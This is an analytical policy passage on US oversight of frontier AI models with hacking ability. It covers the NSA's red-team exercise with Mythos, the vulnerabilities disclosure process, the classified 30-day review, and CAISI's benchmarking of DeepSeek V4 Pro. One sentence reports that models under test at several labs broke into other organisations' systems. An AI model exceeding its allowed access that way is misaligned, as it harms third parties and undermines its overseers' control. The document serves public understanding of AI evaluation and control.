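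On 23 June an official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

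The difference is large, because an attacker may be unable to reach the program that contains a vulnerability or to get past the other defences around it. "Broke into" implies that somebody overcame those obstacles. The official's wording leaves open whether the model, or the people using it, later broke in.

Neither source is ideal. Warner receives intelligence briefings, but he was paraphrasing a conversation to support a policy he wanted. The official spoke anonymously and had an obvious reason to reassure people about the security of classified networks. The safest reading, common to the later accounts, is that Mythos was used as a tool in an authorised exercise that found flaws very quickly.

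### The missing details

AISI's report on Zero Energy gave the starting position and the number of runs, and listed the missing defences. No comparable details are public for the NSA's exercise, and four gaps affect what the claim could mean.

The access Mythos started with matters most. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so a foreign attacker would first have to cross that gap, perhaps by bribing an employee or tampering with equipment. A red team can begin inside with permission, and this one may also have had source code or network diagrams. If Mythos started with a valid login, it got from an ordinary account to places that account shouldn't reach, which is serious but isn't the same as breaking in from outside.

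The number of systems is also unclear. "Almost all" could mean eight out of ten systems that the red team had picked, or hundreds across the government. "Our" could mean the NSA's own systems or everybody's. The team may have started with systems it already suspected were weak, and nobody has said which version of Mythos it used.

It is also unknown whether anyone was defending the systems. If the defenders knew about the exercise and left the red team alone, the speed measures only how quickly the flaws were found. If they tried to stop the red team and failed, the NSA had evidence in June about how such attacks fare against active defenders, a question AISI still couldn't answer in December.

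The fourth gap is human help. NSA red teams include some of the most experienced hackers in the world. The speedup from weeks to hours might describe how much faster such a team works with Mythos. That would be a notable result, but it would not show what the model can do alone. AISI's agents on Zero Energy had no human guidance.

Even the weakest version of the claim suggests that classified systems contained flaws that earlier checks had missed or nobody had repaired, and that a team with Mythos could find at least some of them in an afternoon or so. This is plausible. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) identifies old and custom-built systems, which are hard to modernise, as the places where AI speeds up the search for flaws. The security practitioners it consulted recommended dividing networks into isolated parts and improving detection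 now, while planning longer-term upgrades.

The claim doesn't support the fear that a criminal with Mythos could have read American secrets, nor does it show that Mythos was more capable than other models. The NSA published no comparison with other models on the same systems. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press. They too were arguing for a policy change, an end to restrictions on Anthropic, but many said they regularly used other models for security work.

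### Assessor, defender, customer and attacker

In the Microsoft trial, the NSA assessed what a model could do. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, expanded that role by bringing the agency into the vetting of new models. In the red-team exercise, the NSA was acting as a defender, because it is responsible for protecting the government's classified networks.

The NSA is also a customer. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in August that it wanted access to a wide range of models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Some NSA analysts had lost Mythos 5 in June, when the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models and the company disabled them for everyone. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) describes the earlier blacklisting as government retaliation.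 Both disputes were between Anthropic and other parts of the government, and the NSA had to work around them.

The NSA also breaks into foreign networks. In June the Financial Times reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were inside the agency to help adapt the model. The newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful against countries such as China and Iran, but didn't know whether the engineers were helping with live operations. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of Cyber Command, which Rudd also leads, said on a panel that the military's purpose was partly "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous". He told Axios that Cyber Command wanted the strongest models available, including Chinese ones, but would never release a tool without human control.

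These jobs overlap even within David Imbordino's cybersecurity directorate at the NSA, which both collects intelligence and defends networks, according to Defense One. The overlap helps because people who break into networks know what defenders tend to miss. But the jobs could conflict if Mythos found an unknown flaw in Windows. The NSA should want Microsoft to fix it, because American agencies run Windows, but may also prefer to keep it secret so that it can break into foreign ministries that use Windows.

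### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

The US government has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) explains that the first Trump administration published the current charter in November 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked top-secret NSA attack tools. One of those tools had helped spread WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. The NSA had kept the flaw behind that tool secret for its own use, and the leak allowed others to exploit it.

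The process covers flaws that are both newly discovered and not publicly known. Under the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), it runs as follows:

1. The agency that has found a flaw reports it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat alerts the other participating agencies within one business day. Those with a stake have five business days to agree or object.
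3. If an agency objects, specialists from the agencies involved try to settle the matter within seven business days.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by consensus if it can and otherwise by a vote. The board has members from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
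5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at the case again every year.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Members weigh how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what the government would gain by exploiting it. The NSA runs the secretariat, though it has the most obvious interest of any agency in keeping flaws secret.

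Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit before becoming White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret. He wrote that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). But Jason Healey and Michael Daniel write in *After the Flood* (2026) that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them.

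Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the large number of flaws AI is expected to find. The board normally meets once a month, and the process is designed for specialists to discuss disputed flaws one by one. Anthropic's scan of open-source software alone produced thousands of findings that the model rated as serious. If even a small fraction of that many flaws reached the board, its members would have to decide by category or let the agency that found the flaws decide.

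As models like Mythos spread, the board should also become more willing to disclose flaws. A secret flaw is worth keeping only while rivals don't know about it. If the NSA can find it in hours with a commercial model, a foreign service with a similar model may find it soon afterwards, and in the meantime American hospitals and banks remain exposed. But an agency that expects others to discover its secret flaws may want to use them while it can.

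Some of the red teams' findings probably never reached the board. The charter excludes poorly configured devices, which intruders often exploit, and it states that agreements with companies or foreign partners can limit what the government discloses. More importantly, the board rules only on flaws, and the charter doesn't call for Commerce or Treasury to review the NSA's verdict on whether a new model is dangerous.

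### Should the NSA lead the assessment of models?

The NSA exploits software flaws, so it might exaggerate the danger of Mythos, a model that finds them. Keeping the model restricted gives the agency a head start over foreign services and leaves the flaws it already knows about unrepaired for longer. It might instead play the danger down to stay on good terms with the developer, whose engineers work in the NSA's offices. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing because the tests are classified.

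Defenders of the NSA's role can reply that only an agency that attacks networks can judge an attack tool. The NSA knows how real targets differ from simulated ones and what foreign services can already do without AI. It can also try a model on classified networks, which no civilian institute could do without its cooperation.

The word "only" is too strong, because civilians can also find out what a model does on a test network, as AISI and Irregular did when they tested GPT-6 Astra. The NSA's experience matters more for judging how much difference the model would make to a capable state, or whether a well-defended target would withstand an attack.

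That is a good reason for the NSA to take part, but it hardly justifies giving the agency the final say. A civilian body could run and publish the main tests, with NSA staff helping to design them and adding a classified opinion, much as the NCSC helped with Zero Energy. This would work only if the NSA shared enough of what it knows, and it has reasons not to. Its handling of the Mythos exercise isn't encouraging. It could probably have said, without revealing much to attackers, whether the red team started inside the networks and whether anyone was defending them. Instead, it declined to comment and left the public with a disputed paraphrase.

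## United States: the NSA's classified threshold and the 30-day review

On 2 June 2026, nine days before Senator Warner described the Mythos exercise, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA a formal role in judging new models. The order puts the agency's director in charge of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then let the government examine them before anyone else outside the company has access. The tests are classified, and two months after the order, officials declined to publish the rules for the rest of the process.

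### What the order requires

The third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with new models. In it, Trump gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmarking process that tests how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold above which a model is covered. By then they also had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered, and can give it access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the company's secrets. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

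Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release "to other trusted partners", so the government gets the model first, then the partners, then everyone else. Press accounts, including Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, often describe the 30 days as the last month before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so a developer that followed every step could end up holding a model back from the public for much longer than a month.

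The order also specifies who must consult whom.

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tests and design the framework | Treasury; NSA, for the Secretary of Defense; CISA, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff; the president's science and technology assistant; NIST, for the Secretary of Commerce | 1 August |
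| Make the determination on covered models | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director; science and technology assistant; director of CISA; other Defense officials as appropriate | None |
| Issue directives to protect civilian government networks | CISA, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Office of Management and Budget; national security adviser; National Cyber Director | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director; NSA; CISA | 2 July |

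NIST helps design the system but isn't on the list of advisers for the determination, even though it houses CAISI. The officials on that list can only advise, so the NSA's director can call a model covered even if the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA both think it is harmless.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. The sentence giving him this power follows one about setting the threshold, so "such a determination" could mean either the threshold or the verdict on a particular model. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) took it to mean the verdict. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) took it to mean both, which would make the director responsible for setting the threshold and applying it.

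Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order's final section adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Most of the rest concerns defence. CISA must help state authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This is an odd assignment for an agency that had no access to Mythos itself that spring. The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to deal with the many flaws that AI tools find. It would confirm which flaws are real, decide which to repair first, and coordinate scanning so that several organisations don't search the same software and send its maintainers the same report. Company participation is voluntary. The Congressional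 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 2 July as the Treasury's deadline for forming it. The clearinghouse addresses a real bottleneck, since repairs lag far behind discoveries. But the Treasury must consult the NSA, among other agencies, and the NSA has its own uses for unrepaired flaws.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense reported that this draft set the access period at 90 days. David Sacks, the adviser who had accused Anthropic of scare tactics, reportedly led the opposition to it. He called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive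 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory.

Sacks's concern about delay was reasonable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released its successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, so a 90-day review of the first model would still have been running when the second was released.

Thirty days is a reasonable time for running tests. It is close to the appropriate period under the European Union's code of practice, and far longer than AISI spent on GPT-6.2 Astra. Thirty days is a bigger problem for repairs, which usually get 90. Even if officials began scanning with a new model on the first day, many fixes wouldn't be ready a month later.

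### One model's path through the review

In a hypothetical case, an American company is a few months from releasing Heron, a model that may be better at hacking than anything on sale. Heron is closed, meaning customers use it through the company's service and can't download it.

The company starts by asking the government whether Heron would be covered. The order lets it ask while the model is still in development, but at a briefing in August officials reportedly wanted models as close to launch-ready as possible. The fullest account of that briefing is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Reports suggested that the framework applies to closed models that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and present a "national-security risk". Her source said officials had not clearly defined either term, so Heron's developers can only guess whether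 it qualifies. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than from a single agency, would handle the review.

Almost everything about the next step, the classified tests, is secret. They are known to measure hacking ability, so a model wouldn't cross the order's threshold just because it could help design a pathogen. The public doesn't know whether the testers remove a model's safeguards, how many attempts they allow or how much computing the model may use, and those choices can decide the result. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview suggest that Heron might fall below the threshold with less computing and above it with more.

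The NSA's director then makes the determination. The public knows whom he must consult, but the threshold is classified. The order sets no deadline for a decision, does not require him to give reasons and provides no appeal. Officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expects participating companies to learn their own scores but warns that developers without security clearance might not.

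If Heron is covered, the company may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The order lists protections for the company, including limits on use and safeguards against leaks by insiders. According to Nolan, reviewers would keep the model in a high-security environment and log access in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". She thinks this may apply to the company's own staff. If so, cooperation would burden a developer that uses its unreleased models internally, but the review would also cover this period of internal use, which most proposals for regulating AI ignore. Nobody outside the process knows what starts the 30-day period or whether officials can extend it.

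Next, the company and the government choose the trusted partners. About 100 organisations had early access by August, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), and officials had not published the selection criteria, if any exist. A bank with early access could use Heron to find security flaws in its own systems weeks before a rival without access could do the same.

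Finally, the company releases Heron. Under the order it doesn't need permission, and it could have skipped the access period. It is unknown what happens if the reviewers object. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither side has to disclose the results or say whether the company took part, so the public may not learn that a review took place.

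### GPT-5.6, held back before the rules existed

In June, before officials had finished the framework, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The offices made the request even though the order gives their heads only an advisory role in deciding which models are covered.

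OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and had expected a staggered release at most. Instead, it launched the model on 26 June with about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes this more mildly, saying that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also says that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including network defenders.

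On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. The restrictions had lasted 13 days, well within the order's 30, but about six weeks had passed since the first previews. The government published no finding about the model, so it's impossible to tell whether a problem was found or fixed during those 13 days, or whether officials simply needed time to feel comfortable.

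Other developers were cooperating too. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 3 August, the White House confirmed this to CBS News, whose report, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, gave no details of the contents. The next day, the administration presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies.

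Accounts differ on how much the companies had already seen. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the leading developers had not yet seen the details on the morning of the meeting. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, from the Croatian news site tportal, cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had sent comments on a draft. Both could be true if the final version differed from the draft. Either way, smaller companies had less chance to influence the rules.

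The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. The administration told them it didn't plan to publish the framework. A White House official quoted by tportal said the White House wouldn't necessarily release a document just because it was unclassified. This suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified and that the White House is keeping that part secret by choice, not because the law requires it. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

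The White House reportedly told developers that the programme wouldn't include open-weight models. This excludes Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, though their developers were unlikely to submit them to a voluntary American review before release anyway. American open-weight developers are unsure whether they could submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also limits what the review can achieve. Reviewing a closed model for a month gives defenders some time before an open-weight equivalent appears, but nobody in the programme examines the equivalent. The NSA could test such a model on its own once it's public, since the order doesn't restrict the covered label to closed models.

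In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Access for testing and access for use

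Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a directive with a different purpose, to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has 15 addressees, including the secretaries of State, Treasury, Defense and Energy, but not Commerce. In it, the president told agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, give national security staff the most advanced models without delay, and buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The Pentagon had already agreed with eight AI companies in May to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum.

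The memorandum also affects bargaining between the government and developers. Agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). It is unclear whether declining a voluntary review could count towards such a pattern. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer with a large Pentagon contract probably wouldn't risk declining one.

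Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models". Reports at the time linked the remark to the review programme, but it fits the memorandum at least as well. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing a model for security. Kosiba didn't name the companies involved or say whether any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model, and his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully running.

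During a review, a developer lends the NSA a model so that the agency can judge its dangers, under limits on how the agency may use it, whereas a customer expects to put the model to work. If the NSA wants to be both reviewer and customer, the developer has to trust that people who receive the model for review won't also put it to work. The order allows for "use" restrictions during the review, but their wording is part of the unpublished framework.

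### The accord on "super intelligence"

By September the administration was also asking developers to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump wants the government to adopt for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document that commits the companies to four layers of control. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

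The accord followed several incidents in which models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. It is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and applies during training and after release. But it is weaker in that, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company arranges its own outside assessment, so two companies could pass very different assessments.

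Members of the administration's AI task force met with the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended; keep them from breaking into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
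| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Four weeks is enough time to sign a contract with an auditor, but probably not for the auditor to examine much. The dates still give outsiders something to check, unlike the August framework. An audit doesn't replace a government review, since an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without knowing whether the model would help a hostile intelligence service.

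### Is it voluntary?

In June, the law firm Cooley told its clients that the order's text didn't make participation mandatory or create new civil liability. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) agreed that the scheme was voluntary in form, but pointed out how much machinery it set up for something nobody had to use.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected on the day Trump signed the order. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, adding that the NSA applies the label using a test that companies can neither see nor contest. He is right that the order lets the director apply the label without a developer's consent. But the NSA can't test a model it can't access, so a company that keeps an unreleased model to itself will probably avoid the label until launch, when the agency can get the model like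 any other customer. The order attaches no penalty to the label, though other parts of the government or nervous customers might act on it.

Critics say a licensing system has emerged here. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the company shut them down for everyone. OpenAI then accepted limits on GPT-5.6. When Commerce later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models, it said the company had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic and that every future release now faces the threat of export controls. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have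 been legitimate, but objects that one president can decide who releases what, and when, without telling anyone why.

The Center doesn't prove why OpenAI complied. The company may have shared some of the government's concerns, and it had been briefing officials before the restrictions on Anthropic. But OpenAI said publicly that the limits came at the government's request and weren't its preferred approach, so the delay wasn't simply its own idea. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She notes that the president can't make a review compulsory by executive order alone. He would need a power that Congress has already granted, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence.

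The scheme's critics include free-market and libertarian analysts as well as Trump's usual opponents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it might prove more burdensome than Biden's policy. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that the government could use the choice of trusted partners against companies it was in dispute with. Among legal scholars, Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider objections.

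Defenders can point to the disclaimer in Section 3 and to Trump's refusal to sign the 90-day version. A president who wanted to license AI models would have had little reason to cut the review by two-thirds. Defenders can also justify the secrecy, because public tests could show foreign services which attacks American agencies can detect, as Hickok acknowledges despite her criticism. A developer could also tune a model to score just below a published threshold. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence, and that a government would want to keep that head start private anyway. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it also confirms that the review isn't only about public safety.

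The danger of publishing the tests doesn't justify hiding everything else. De Mooy, who accepts that the government should review such models, compares the scheme with export controls on encryption. For decades those rules stated the key length above which a product needed scrutiny, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The AI equivalent might be a list of the abilities that trigger a review, or a threshold for the computing used in training. American bills have used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. De Mooy would treat such a number only as a first screen, because later training can make a model more dangerous without using much computing.

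She also wants officials to let a developer release its model if the review period ends without a decision, and to publish when that period starts, what decisions they can reach and how many models they have reviewed. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this information, and AISI published much more about Zero Energy. The US administration, however, had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

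"De facto licensing" describes the release of GPT-5.6 better than it describes the order. For two weeks, OpenAI couldn't sell its model freely without White House agreement, whatever the legal basis. The order contains no such requirement, and officials hadn't written the framework at the time. Whether the phrase still fits depends on what happens to a developer that refuses a review and releases its model anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has tried this, since the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement and none has to disclose whether it takes part.

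Critics disagree about the remedy. The Federation of American Scientists would keep the classified tests but have research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the NSA's standards and assessments. The government would still make the final decision. The centres have the staff and secure buildings for the work, and don't depend on money from AI companies. But the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, sponsors much of their work, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, would go further. Her bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework, where she says people can see and question it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject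 to disclosure and review by the courts. The government could then compel a developer to wait, but the developer would know the legal basis and could challenge the decision in court.

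## United States: the Commerce Department's testers and the struggle over who leads

When Executive Order 14409 put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models are covered, CAISI, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, was already testing frontier models before release. It had agreements with five leading American developers.

### One office, three names

The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Under Elizabeth Kelly, a technology adviser to President Biden, it worked on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. It reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024.

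In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Although this language suggested a retreat from testing, the core job stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. That job was to find out whether models could help people hack or make biological and chemical weapons. A month after the renaming, the president's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to lead assessments of models that bear on national security.

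The office's third name followed an order, reported by ExecutiveGov in October 2026, that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NIST's official page for the office is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The NSA's AI centre also changed its name. The NSA called it the AI Security Center (AISC) when listing its data security guidance in May 2025, and NIST called it the Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC) when announcing joint guidance in October 2026.

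### What the agreements allow

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two 2024 agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Under all of these agreements, the government can test a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none.

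The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can compare a model's output with secret information that the government won't give to companies. They need that comparison to tell whether the model has worked out a weapons design, or a hacking method that only a few states use.

CAISI can't employ a specialist in every weapon, so it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members are experts on AI and national security from several agencies. Evaluators from across the government may take part in tests, and they regularly give CAISI feedback through the taskforce. NIST lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence community among the bodies that CAISI works with on methods and tests. An NSA specialist can therefore help test an OpenAI model while CAISI keeps the relationship with OpenAI,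 much as the NCSC reviewed Zero Energy for AISI. The May announcement gives no example of a test that the taskforce changed, so it is hard to tell how much the security agencies contribute.

Companies also benefit from the arrangement. Microsoft said it would work with the government's scientists to build shared datasets and procedures for testing its models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes this as an exchange in which the government contributes its expertise and the company contributes its experience of running AI at a global scale. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with AISI.

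No developer has to sign an agreement with CAISI, and neither developers nor officials have to act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation. It also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is a fairly weak measure of CAISI's work, since CAISI may report its findings privately, and NIST has credited it with security improvements at both companies. Still, it suggests that the British testers' access produced more results in 2026 than the American testers' access did.

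### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro without DeepSeek

CAISI needs no agreement with a developer to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and it published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026).

The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on rented cloud servers. They didn't send any questions to DeepSeek's own service, so the company couldn't see the test or give them a different model from the one it had published. But a mistake in setting up such a large model can lower its scores without anyone noticing. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and then repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond. It got the same result, which made a setup error unlikely.

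It gave the model nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with three American models.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
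| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All fields | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who have sat different papers. CAISI treats each model as a pupil with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

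p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, with each of the five fields counting equally. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points below GPT-5.5, which makes its odds about 14 times worse. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, it would succeed about once in 15 attempts.

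CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. The models score similarly on mathematics and the science questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics sets. It falls well behind on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Neither set is public, so a developer can't have trained its model on the answers. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which come from a public collection, so leaked answers can't fully explain the gap.

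CAISI's finding that Chinese models are further behind than they look invites suspicion, because its duties include assessing the competition with China and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. However, CAISI committed itself to its set of tests before seeing the results. It also reported things that an advocate would have left out, including that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs. Across the seven, DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

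The eight-month figure is of limited use to a cyber agency because hacking makes up only a fifth of it. The hacking score rests on one benchmark of 285 challenges, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% from a subset of them. When CAISI tested the next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, it calculated a separate lag for hacking. GLM-5.2 matched an American model about six months older overall but only about four months older in hacking, so a ministry that planned around the overall figure would overestimate how much time it has.

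### Four days in charge, and an order to stop publishing

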